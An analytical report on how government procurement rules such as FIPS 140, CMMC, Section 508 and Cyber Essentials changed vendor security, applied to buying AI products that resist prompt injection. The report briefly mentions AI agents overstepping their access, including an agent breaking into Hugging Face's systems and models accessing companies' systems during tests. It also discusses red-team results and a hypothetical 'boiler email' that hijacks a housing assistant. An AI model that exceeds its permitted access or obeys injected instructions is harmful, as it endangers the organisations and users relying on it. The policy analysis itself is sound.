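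The fall in algorithm errors suggests that vendors learned from the tests. They knew the right answers and could check their own software before paying a laboratory. Preparing for such a test does no harm, because vendors pass by implementing the algorithm correctly. The share of flawed modules did not fall, perhaps because new vendors kept arriving with new designs, or because a module can fail in many more ways than an algorithm.

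### Broken USB drives and long queues

In January 2010, the German security company SySS showed that it could open encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. The drives had FIPS 140-2 certificates and used strong encryption. But a program on the user's computer checked the password, and if it was correct, the program always sent the drive the same unlocking message. SySS wrote a small program that sent the message directly. NIST initially attributed the fault to the password-checking software rather than the module it had validated, but people who had bought the drives because of the certificate were still exposed.

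Validation has even made a product less secure. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a critical blog post, describes a certified YubiKey that was weaker than the consumer version because the self-tests FIPS required left predictable data in the memory from which the device drew its first random numbers. The post still considers "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum because the rule drove a lot of bad encryption off the market.

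FIPS 140-3, the current edition of the standard, has a section on attacks that, like EUCLEAK, measure a chip's signals from outside, but Celi and colleagues noted in April 2026 that the programme did not yet enforce that section.

The more common complaint is delay, because testing and validation have taken up to two years while vendors update their software every few weeks or months. By February 2024, only 19 modules had completed validation under the new edition, and the programme began granting provisional validations to modules that had been waiting since before January 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*.

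The queue has since shortened. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 244 modules in process in late July, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) shows 183 on November 20. One of these, a storage device from SK hynix, had been waiting for review since August 2025. Waiting can make up most of the delay. An Amazon module tracked in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* waited at least 329 days for its review to begin, then took 48 days to finish.

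These delays can keep better security from customers who must buy validated products. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers in April 2025. Hurst (2026) points out in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that its certificate followed about 19 months later, in November 2026. By December, only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records Hurst had collected covered the new algorithms. Web browsers already used them, but a company that needed validated encryption could face a deadline to switch with no suitable product available.

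Patches cause a similar problem, because a repaired module is no longer the version the laboratory tested. The programme has a separate process for updates that fix known vulnerabilities, but until an update is approved, a buyer may have to choose between a certified module with a flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. Cloud vendors faced a similar choice in 2026, when certificates under the old edition were about to lapse and many replacements were still in the queue. FedRAMP advised that they could adopt the new module early or keep the old one, but should record either choice as a risk.

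### What made vendors change their products

Vendors changed their products when a tester could run the product, show that it had failed and withhold a certificate they needed. Algorithm testing under FIPS 140 is the best example, and the data-clearing rule that separated ACF2 from RACF is another. Vendors mostly produced paperwork when evaluators had to judge a design by reading about it. They could also avoid hard questions by specifying a weak attacker or submitting only part of the product for evaluation.

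Who paid the assessor seems to have mattered less than Anderson's argument suggests. FIPS laboratories depend on vendors for their income, yet they found flaws in about half of the modules, while evaluations by the government's own Orange Book staff led to years of argument over documents. A laboratory probably has less freedom to be lenient when the correct answer is public and NIST reviews the result. Payment by vendors is more worrying when the test depends on judgement, as most tests that attack AI models do.

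Demand mattered too. C2 features reached ordinary customers because vendors could add them to their standard products without driving those customers away. The higher classes required controls that almost nobody outside government wanted, and the government could not support a market for them alone. Resistance to prompt injection is closer to C2 in this respect, since a bank or a hospital has as much use for it as a federal agency. But if a defence slows an assistant down or makes it refuse too many harmless requests, commercial customers may reject it as they rejected mandatory labels.

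The FIPS approach would work well for the ordinary software around an AI model, such as the housing assistant's file permissions, where a test has a right answer. Testing the model itself is more like evaluating a smart-card chip, because the result depends on the skill of the people attacking it. EUCLEAK shows that such people can miss a vulnerability for a long time.

The Windows 2000 and network camera certificates show why buyers, not vendors, should decide which attackers an AI test covers and how much of the product it includes. Buyers could describe these attackers in contracts using the existing European method, which grades attackers by time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment. AI testing would have to be faster, because OpenSSL's certificate took 19 months and an AI vendor may replace its model several times in that period.

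Estonia lost more than two months in 2017 because nobody had told it that its ID cards contained faulty software. Buyers of AI products could find themselves in the same position, because many of these products share the same few models. A city can reduce that risk cheaply by requiring its vendor to disclose which model and version an AI assistant uses and to report any change.

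## Other purchasing rules in software and how vendors responded

Most purchasing rules for software don't require laboratory testing. Buyers have relied on lists of settings, self-assessments, signed forms and basic certificates, with mixed results. The US Air Force got Windows delivered with safer settings, and British organisations with a basic security certificate make far fewer insurance claims than others. But American defence contractors overstated their security for years. In July 2026, the Defense Department suspended the outside checks it had designed to stop this, four months before they would have become a general requirement.

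### Windows for the Air Force

In 2004, the US Air Force was running thousands of different configurations of Microsoft software and patching many of them by hand. A known flaw could stay open on some machines long after Microsoft had released a fix. iTnews' *Air Force consolidates Microsoft contracts to improve security* describes how the Air Force merged 38 software contracts and nine support contracts into two agreements, and planned to replace the thousands of configurations with three.

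The new deal, which also involved Dell, was worth up to $500 million over six years, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, Dell Snag Air Force Deal*. It called for secure standard configurations and prompt patches. The Air Force expected to save $100 million, but its chief information officer, John Gilligan, said "the major driver for us is security", according to Government Technology.

A configuration is a set of choices about features the software already has, such as how long passwords must be, which network services run and whether ordinary users can install programs. The last choice matters because malicious software usually gets the same permissions as the person who opens it. Microsoft worked out the settings with the Air Force, the other armed services, the NSA, NIST and the Department of Homeland Security, according to Heitkamp (2007), a presentation by the Air Force official who led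 the work. The Air Force then made the configuration mandatory for every Windows workstation on its unclassified and classified networks, as Lopez explained to airmen in *Standard desktop configuration keeps AFMC ahead of bad guys*.

The rest of the government soon followed the Air Force. In March 2007 the White House budget office told all agencies to adopt common security settings for Windows, and by 2008 the Air Force had its configuration on more than 500,000 PCs (Route Fifty's *DOD's standards bearer*, 2008). The budget office's order led to the Federal Desktop Core Configuration. Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Emtec responded by shipping new PCs with Windows Vista already set to the federal standard, according to Route Fifty's *FDCC model branches out* (2008).

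Checking was fairly easy because a program could compare a computer's settings with the required list, which NIST published in a form that scanning tools could use. The agencies were less reliable than the manufacturers, and a buyer can loosen the settings on a computer that the vendor delivered secure. *Agencies Need to Implement Federal Desktop Core Configuration Requirements* (GAO, 2010) found that none of the 24 major agencies had applied every setting to all the computers the rule covered.

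People who worked on the Air Force project later said that the time needed to patch Air Force computers fell from about eight weeks to three days. But they had a stake in the project, and patching speed does not measure how often attackers got in.

#### What reached other customers

Anyone could download the federal settings, but a bank that bought an ordinary copy of Windows got them only if its own administrators applied them. Under a similar 2003 deal with the Energy Department, Oracle delivered its database in a secure configuration written by the non-profit Center for Internet Security. eWeek notes that Oracle also offered this configuration to other organisations. Both configurations were optional for other customers, so they helped those that already cared about security and knew the configurations existed.

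Makers of other Windows software probably did more for customers outside government. In June 2007, the White House budget office gave agencies contract language requiring programs for ordinary users to run without administrator privileges and without changing the secure settings. A vendor that rewrote its program to comply had little reason to keep selling the old version to other customers.

Microsoft also had its own reasons to improve security. In August 2004, after worms such as Blaster had embarrassed the company, it released an update to Windows XP that turned on the firewall by default for every customer. This was the most useful change for ordinary users, and it came a few months before the Air Force deal, so it could not have resulted from the deal.

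The Defense Department's 2026 department-wide agreement with Microsoft again lists "standardized baseline configurations" among its benefits, according to the DoD CIO.

### Defence contractors that graded themselves

Defence contractors store sensitive information that isn't classified, such as technical drawings of a weapon part. The US Department of Defense calls this controlled unclassified information (CUI). Since 2016 it has required contractors that hold CUI to meet 110 security requirements from NIST's SP 800-171, which cover file access, passwords, logging, encryption and similar matters on the contractor's own network.

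At first, contractors simply promised to comply. In 2019, the department's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Some did not use multifactor authentication or enforce strong passwords, two of the most basic requirements.

From late 2020, many contractors had to assess themselves and report a score. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it has not met, so the score can fall as low as −203. The score makes a contractor's claim more precise, but a contractor can still report a false one. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant it hired calculated in July 2022 that the true score was −142. The company did not correct its reported score until June 2023, after the government had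 subpoenaed it, and it paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

The government brought that case under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from a company that makes false claims for payment. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* reports that the Justice Department is still bringing such cases. But a case usually needs an insider who reports the company or an investigator who happens to look, so a contractor with a doubtful score could reasonably expect not to be sued.

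#### What CMMC was supposed to add

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the department created in 2020, was a way to check compliance with requirements that mostly existed already. GAO describes its three levels:

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Security requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
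| 2 | CUI | 110 | The contractor, or an accredited outside firm if the CUI is defence-related, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 110, plus 24 more | The department's own assessors, every three years |

Contractors objected to the cost and complexity of the first version, especially small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the industry. In 2021 the department announced a simpler framework and said it would suspend the pilot of the first one, as GAO reported at the time. The revised programme began on November 10, 2025, with self-assessments. Phase II would have made outside certification a condition of winning many contracts from November 10, 2026.

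The department suspended Phase II on July 13, 2026. It told officials to remove outside assessments from open solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next modification or before any extension. The 110 requirements still apply, but the department now checks compliance through self-assessments and a limited number of government-led assessments.

#### The reasons for the suspension

The department gave cost and a shortage of assessors as its main reasons. In a memo quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, it said these were "actively forcing innovative new entrants and small businesses to opt out" of defence work. Air University's *War Department changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification requirements* reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, linked the decision to Defense Secretary Hegseth's plan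 to expand weapons production.

There were too few outside assessors. More than 100,000 contractors would eventually have needed an assessment, but Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, put the number of assessors at around 100, while experts wanted thousands. Each assessor would have had about 1,000 contractors to assess in the three-year cycle, or more than one every working day, and each assessment covers 110 requirements.

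It was also foreseeable. In March, four months before the suspension, GAO warned that the department had not documented how it would cope if there were too few assessors. Officials answered that they could issue waivers. GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the programme and would not ease the shortage.

The argument about cost is weaker, because it is unclear which cost the department means. In 2021 it estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. In the Air University account, Davies cited Small Business Administration reports as evidence of "prohibitive compliance costs". That phrase could cover the security measures as well as the assessment, and the government had already required contractors to take most of those measures for years.

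The contractors' replies support this. The department asked for comments, and its internal summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which draws on reporting by Federal News Network, respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some objected to the price of outside assessment, but it was one expense among several. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* likewise attributes the halt partly to companies' trouble meeting existing standards. If this is right, CMMC became unpopular partly because it was about to reveal how many contractors had not met those standards.

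Davies made a different argument in September, saying that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment captures a single moment while threats keep changing (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She also pointed out that CMMC does not cover the machinery on a manufacturer's production line. Both criticisms are fair, but they are reasons to improve the outside check rather than do without one, because a self-assessment has the same two limits and is less reliable.

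Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department who had earlier led the creation of CMMC, opposed any loosening of the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, accepted that the programme had unnecessary costs and was interpreted inconsistently, but defended outside verification, without which the programme would lose its main purpose. Davies said that more than half of those who responded supported the pause, which is unsurprising because so many of them were companies awaiting assessment.

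#### Where the review stands

A task force had 60 days, until mid-September, to recommend changes. On September 9 its staff were still reading more than 1,100 responses, by Davies's count, totaling over 10,000 pages. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems lists clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI, credit for work done under other security standards, more time to fix some gaps, and a possible narrower restart of Phase II. The department had approved none of these by the end of October.

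The department has not repealed CMMC, and the regulation that created it is unchanged. Redspin, a company that works on CMMC compliance, points out that a memo cannot repeal the regulation without formal rulemaking. But officials declined to rule out cancelling the programme.

#### What contractors did in the meantime

*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) found that reported scores were at an all-time high in August, although contractors doubted their accuracy. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) compared surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath and found a similar gap between what contractors believed and what they could prove. Both companies sell compliance products or services to contractors, so they profit from such doubts. But given the Inspector General's findings and the MORSECORP case,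 some of the high scores are probably inaccurate.

Some contractors spent heavily to prepare for outside certification. But companies that waited saved money in both 2021 and 2026, so contractors will find the next deadline harder to take seriously.

Any improvement from CMMC may not reach a contractor's other customers. The programme covers the systems that hold the government's information, so a company can build a small separate network for defence work and leave the rest of its business unchanged. CMMC also doesn't examine what the contractor sells. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act lets the department build its AI security rules on CMMC, and those rules would then have both limits.

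### A signed form for software suppliers

In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds that many federal agencies used. In September 2022, as part of the Biden administration's response, the White House budget office told agencies in memo M-22-18 to use only software whose producers attested that they followed secure development practices.

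The form that CISA finalised in March 2024 required a software producer to make four main statements: that it developed its software in a secure environment, made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, kept records of where its components came from, and checked for vulnerabilities with automated tools or similar methods. The chief executive or an authorised employee signed for the company, and a knowingly false statement could be a crime. Agencies had to collect forms for critical software from June 2024 and for other software from September.

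A producer could attest for itself or hire an accredited assessor. If it could not attest to everything, it could describe the gaps and its plan for closing them, and an agency could then keep using the software with the budget office's permission. A company with poor practices could therefore admit them without necessarily losing the sale.

The design was better than CMMC's in one respect. A software company usually has one development process for all its customers, so if the form led a vendor to secure the servers where it builds its products, every customer would benefit, whereas a separate network for defence drawings helps only the Defense Department.

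But the form only recorded vendors' practices, and agencies did not have to attack the software or count its flaws. In January 2025 President Biden ordered vendors to submit evidence with their forms and CISA to verify the forms. President Trump cancelled those additions in June 2025, before they could have much effect. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the general mandate, saying it was burdensome and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form.

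The mandate had applied to critical software for about 19 months. The government complained that the forms were mostly paperwork, but it had chosen not to fix that weakness when it dropped its plan to check the forms, which it did before dropping the forms themselves.

### Accessibility reports under Section 508

Federal purchasing rules for accessibility offer a useful comparison with security requirements because outsiders can test the result. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, enforceable since 2001, requires federal agencies to buy technology that disabled people can use, with some exceptions. The standard is fairly precise. For example, an image needs a text description that a screen reader can read aloud, and a form must work without a mouse.

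Vendors fill in a template that an industry association created with GSA, stating whether their own product supports each item in the standard. Agencies and universities use the completed reports to compare products.

Laura DeLancey, a university librarian, tested these claims in *Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation* (2015). She compared vendors' reports on their library databases with the results of automated accessibility checks, and found products that failed items their vendors claimed to support. In *Filling the Gap in Database Usability* (2020), Samuel Willis and Faye O'Reilly also concluded that libraries should not rely on vendors' documents alone. Both studies were small and covered only one kind of product. Still, the vendors had little excuse, since they could have run the same checks before filling in the form.

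Some vendors did improve their products. Adobe added support for screen readers to Acrobat in 2001, just as Section 508 became enforceable, and promoted it to federal buyers. Everyone who bought that version got the feature, just as ordinary customers had got the access controls that the Orange Book required. The timing suggests that the rule helped, although Adobe had other reasons to serve disabled users.

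Enforcement of Section 508 is weak. A disabled person can complain about or sue the agency, but the rule gives nobody a claim against the vendor. An agency can also buy an inaccessible product if no accessible one meets its needs. In GSA's government-wide assessment for 2023, more than 20 years after the rule took effect, fewer than 30% of agencies' most-viewed web pages, documents and other electronic content fully met the standard. Agencies produced some of that content themselves, so vendors are only partly responsible.

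The comparison is discouraging for AI attestations, because vendors got even yes-or-no questions wrong, such as whether an image has a text description. A claim that an assistant "resists prompt injection" is much vaguer, and a buyer would find it harder to show that it was false.

### Cyber Essentials

The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, covers only five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, user access and protection from malware. Since October 2014, suppliers have needed its certificate, or evidence of equivalent controls, for central government contracts that involve personal information or certain IT services.

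For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, the supplier answers a questionnaire, a senior person signs it, and an outside certification body reviews the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the supplier's computers, for instance by scanning them for missing updates. A small firm pays a few hundred pounds for the basic certificate but may have to spend more to put the controls in place.

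Jose Such and colleagues at Lancaster University examined whether the controls work and later published the research as *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019). They took 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet with readily available tools, and worked out whether the five controls would block such attacks on the networks of real small companies. The controls would wholly or partly block nearly all of them. The study did not cover a patient attacker who writes new tools for one target, and the scheme is not presented as protection against one.

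In the government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation* (2024), about four-fifths of the certified organisations surveyed were confident that the controls protected them against common internet attacks. This is weak evidence, since people who have paid for a certificate tend to think well of it. The government also cites insurance data in which organisations with the controls made 92% fewer claims. But organisations that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with, so some of that difference would have appeared without the scheme. Measuring how much would require comparing similar firms with and without certification, or the same firms before and after it.

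A certificate normally covers the supplier's whole organisation, so other customers benefit when the supplier installs updates faster. The certificate does not cover the product the supplier sells.

The purchasing rule has had limited reach beyond government suppliers. Most British firms never bid for the contracts that require Cyber Essentials, and only about 3% of businesses reported following it in the 2025 breaches survey, more than ten years after the rule began.

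### Whether outside checks and lost sales explain the results

| Rule | What the buyer required | Who checked | What vendors changed | Did other customers benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force and federal desktop settings | Windows in a set, secure configuration | The buyer, with scanning tools | Microsoft and PC makers delivered the settings | They could adopt the settings, but not by default |
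| Defence contractor security | 110 requirements on the contractor's network | Mostly the contractor | Some invested heavily; reported scores rose but are doubtful | Only where the contractor improved its whole network |
| Secure software attestation | A signed statement about development practices | Mostly the vendor | The form recorded practices, not changes to products | Any change to a shared development process would reach them |
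| Section 508 | Accessible products | Mostly the vendor, in its own report | Some added features, but some reports were wrong | Yes, where the vendor changed its standard product |
| Cyber Essentials | Five basic controls | An outside body; hands-on tests only at the higher level | Certified firms adopted the controls | Yes, through a safer supplier, but not a safer product |

One explanation for these results is that a rule works when somebody other than the vendor checks compliance and the vendor expects to lose sales if it fails. A simple model shows why both conditions would matter. Suppose a vendor cares only about money. It will make an improvement if

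*p* × *s* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that a checker finds the weakness, *s* is the chance that the buyer then refuses the product, *V* is the profit at stake and *C* is the cost of the improvement. Say the profit is $200,000 and the improvement costs $40,000. If *p* and *s* are both one half, the vendor expects to lose $50,000 by doing nothing, so it makes the improvement. If the buyer almost never refuses a product and *s* is only 0.1, the expected loss falls to $10,000 and the vendor leaves the weakness alone. If either chance is zero, the rule gives the vendor no reason to act at all.

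Several cases fit this model. The chance of catching a failure, *p*, was low for Section 508 reports because few buyers repeated the vendor's tests. It was also low for defence contractors before CMMC, and the programme's suspension kept it low. FIPS 140 required testing by an outside laboratory and barred sales of products that failed, and vendors fixed the flaws. FedRAMP's reviewers found the gaps in Microsoft's GCC High, but agencies already depended on the product, so the loss of sales, *s*, was close to zero.

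The Air Force case fits less well. The service could hardly have stopped using Windows, and Microsoft knew it. But the $500 million deal made *V* very large, and *C* was small because Microsoft only had to change existing settings. Even a slight risk of losing the business was therefore enough to persuade it. The Air Force could also inspect every machine itself, so it didn't need an outside certifier. Microsoft might have behaved differently if the contract had required it to rewrite Windows.

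Cyber Essentials is also hard to explain, because certified firms make fewer insurance claims even though the basic certificate relies on suppliers' own answers. The controls are cheap, so more suppliers may find it easier to comply than to lie. Alternatively, the firms that apply may already be more careful. The available evidence is not enough to separate these explanations.

Five cases are too few to settle the matter, especially as the rules required different things. The federal desktop standard and Cyber Essentials covered measures that almost any competent vendor could take, while CMMC applied 110 requirements to small machine shops. High compliance costs discourage vendors from complying and buyers from enforcing the rule, because a buyer that refused most of its suppliers would have few left to buy from.

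CMMC shows that this can happen even to the largest military customer in the world. The department announced a strict check without making sure enough people could do it, then withdrew it when the queue threatened production. An AI buyer could easily repeat this mistake. People who can attack a language model well are probably scarcer than people who can check a password policy, and each new version of a model needs another test. A buyer that demanded an expert red team from every AI vendor at once would soon be issuing waivers. It would do better to start with the few products that combine hostile input with sensitive data, such as the housing assistant, and let vendors of marketing software rely on automated tests until there are more testers.

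## How AI vendors have responded to buyers so far

Some AI developers now publish detailed results from attack tests, but there seems to be no well-documented case of a developer doing so because a buyer required it. The closest study of how vendors answer government buyers looked at a disclosure form. More than half of the vendors reported no performance results of any kind on it.

### What vendors wrote on the GovAI FactSheet

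US state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023 to share practical tools for governing AI, and more than 600 public bodies now take part. Its FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for vendors about what a product does, what data trained it and how well it performs. No law requires vendors to answer, but they have to complete the FactSheet to join the coalition. They also pledge, in the coalition's registry form, to keep their FactSheets up to date.

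*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers used a rubric from CDT to score each one from 1 to 3 for how much useful information it gave. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and attended coalition meetings for months.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on evaluation and testing. Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. Other vendors gave a number that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". One answered the question about performance with the time its product saved on writing reports. None of the reported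 evaluations used a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products.

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* gives vendors little reason to mention attacks. Under "Robustness", it asks how the product handles outliers, which are unusual inputs that arise by chance, and whether decisions that staff overrule are used to recalibrate it. No question covers jailbreaks, prompt injection or red teaming, so the vendor of the housing assistant could answer every question fully and truthfully without telling the city how the assistant would handle the boiler email.

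### Why vendors treated the form as marketing

The coalition puts completed FactSheets in a searchable public registry, where they may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its FactSheet. A company writing for potential customers is likely to describe its strengths. Vendors also expected competitors to use public records laws to obtain anything they told a government, and they regarded their methods as their main advantage.

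Vendors face few consequences for vague answers. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, and leave each government to judge the quality of the answers. Some officials did not want technical detail anyway. One said that what mattered was how the product solved the problem.

Some vendors could not answer fully because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on. This is a reasonable excuse for leaving out training data, but a weaker one for leaving out attack tests, because a vendor can attack its own finished product without knowing how the model was trained.

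Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful for starting a conversation. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". That tells a buyer very little, but an official can then ask who the reviewers are and what they check. One agency employee said a vendor had answered more openly because it trusted the agency not to use an imperfect answer against it. In TechBetter's *New research*, one of the study's four researchers advises agencies to judge a FactSheet by whether it gives them enough to start that conversation. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that agencies judge quality through audits, pilots and product tests, and that the coalition not base a quality certificate on FactSheets alone.

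### What the form can show about binding requirements

The study is good evidence that asking vendors questions is not enough. Hardly anyone checked the answers, and a poor answer rarely seems to have lost a vendor the sale, so both chances in the previous section's model of vendor incentives were low. Vendors therefore had little to gain from running a new test or reporting an unflattering result.

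A binding requirement could change both conditions, so we cannot infer from the study how vendors would respond to one. A contract can specify the test, keep the results confidential and penalise a false answer. Confidentiality is especially useful for security, because a published description of a working attack also helps attackers. But a vendor with a sale at stake has more reason to exaggerate, as some did in their accessibility reports under Section 508. Kuehnert and colleagues leave open whether the mandatory documentation in the EU's AI Act will produce better or worse disclosure.

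The scores also measure what vendors disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that tested its product thoroughly but left the box blank would get the same score as one that never tested it. Every vendor in the sample had chosen to take part in a coalition that promotes responsible AI, and vendors outside it may well disclose less.

### xAI and its government customers

Showing that a buyer changed a vendor's testing would take a dated demand, followed by a change the vendor would not have made anyway. The public comments on GSA's draft clause don't show this, because companies such as Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia mainly objected to its terms, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The history of Elon Musk's company xAI comes closer to showing it.

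During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use xAI's chatbot, Grok. One of its concerns was that xAI had done too little red teaming, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal (*Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot*, 2026). This is a rare example of a buyer rejecting a model partly because of inadequate attack testing. But in July 2025, under a new administration, the same office awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. That month xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, though it said it had evaluated the model internally (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025).

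xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed in August. It covered jailbreaks and prompt injection, for which it used AgentDojo, the public test that CAISI had also used. Around the same time, GSA was red teaming Grok and other leading models. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, explained in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok* that GSA tried each model with no instructions from the developer, then with ordinary instructions and then with harmful ones. GSA approved families of models that passed its evaluations. In September it agreed to offer Grok to agencies after its safety team found that Grok 4 met its guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*.

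The timing is consistent with xAI publishing its tests to win over a buyer, but several other explanations fit just as well:

- Critics had attacked xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a report.
- Grok had produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages in July.
- The AI Act's testing duties for the largest models took effect in August.
- xAI released the card together with its own risk management framework, as AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes, so the card may have been part of a plan the company already had.

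xAI said it had run internal evaluations before the July release, so it may have been testing already and only started publishing results with the card.

xAI's later cards make a lasting effect from government buyers look less likely. The attack success rate on AgentDojo was 5% or 1%, depending on the mode, in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). By April 2026 it was 33% in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). xAI did not explain the increase, and it may have used stronger attacks. In July, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reported a low success rate for jailbreaks and gave no result for prompt injection.

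Meanwhile, the government expanded its use of Grok. GSA had kept the chatbot off its platform for trying out models, largely because of safety concerns, and some officials who had reviewed Grok thought it was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning. The Pentagon still gave Grok access to classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) objected that the Pentagon had reportedly ignored concerns from the NSA and GSA. GSA told the Journal that it had rigorously evaluated Grok and followed its procedures.

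xAI did make one change that matches the Pentagon's original complaint by giving outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to red team. The evaluators focused on catastrophic risks, which other developers also ask outsiders to test, so the change may be unrelated to the complaint. xAI may also have done more for its government customers in private. Lawfare points out that the public cannot see the government versions of AI models or the results of agencies' tests.

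### Different tests from vendors with the same customer

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received the same kind of Pentagon contract as xAI in July 2025. In the spring of 2026, VentureBeat found large differences in the attack test results the three companies had published, which might have been more alike if the contracts had required a common test. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings, used attacks that adapted to the model, and paid outsiders to try to break it during a week-long bounty. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks in one setting. Google claimed that Gemini 3 had become more resistant but gave no figure. The companies may have given the Pentagon more uniform results in confidence, but the contracts did not lead them to publish any.

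Anthropic published the most at a time when its federal business was in danger. The president had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and The CyberWire reported that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have settled a dispute over how the military could use the model. Anthropic may still have hoped to win agencies back, since the White House was reportedly preparing to relax the order. But in February, before the order, it had already broken down its results by setting and number of attempts, and it kept doing so afterward.

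Competition for corporate customers is a more plausible explanation. Companies that let an AI agent browse the web or edit their code obviously have reason to care whether a hostile page can take it over. But Anthropic also has its own safety policy and might have published these results without customer pressure. VentureBeat advises buyers to ask vendors for tests that use adaptive attacks and outside testers, which suggests that many buyers do not yet ask.

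Not every buyer gets the protection behind the best results, either. Anthropic reported a very low attack success rate in the browser with its full safeguards on, but those safeguards come with its own products, not with the model that companies rent through its programming interface. If the housing assistant's vendor rented its model this way, it would have to build its own defences.

Certification announcements are also inconclusive. AIUC-1 probably led to at least some attack tests at ElevenLabs and UiPath, but neither company said in its announcement how much testing it had done beforehand. OpenAI's FedRAMP authorization did not require such tests.

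In one contract, a buyer obtained a commitment about a model's safeguards. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays a report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its own. Changing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it easier for outsiders to hijack, but the Pentagon was not asking Google for a more robust model.

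### Safety proposals to protect federal contracts

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 large technology companies were proposing safety measures to the White House "to keep federal contracts flowing". This is the most direct report that fear of losing government sales influenced what AI companies offered. It does not show that any company ran a new attack test or changed a product.

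The contracts' influence on vendors is also hard to separate from that of other events. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that the White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on August 4 to discuss reviewing advanced models before launch. OpenAI's agent had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had accessed three companies' systems during security tests, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests*. Incidents like these would have pushed the companies to propose something even if none had a federal contract.

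AI vendors also faced possible legislation. A member of Congress wanted the pending FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A company that expects a new law has good reason to offer voluntary measures first. In September the White House announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

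The August framework was voluntary, so it was not a purchase requirement. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor reports that developers would submit models 30 days before release for an evaluation of their cybersecurity risks. If this mainly means testing whether a model can break into other people's computers, it would reveal little about adversarial robustness, because a model that is bad at hacking could do well and still obey the boiler email.

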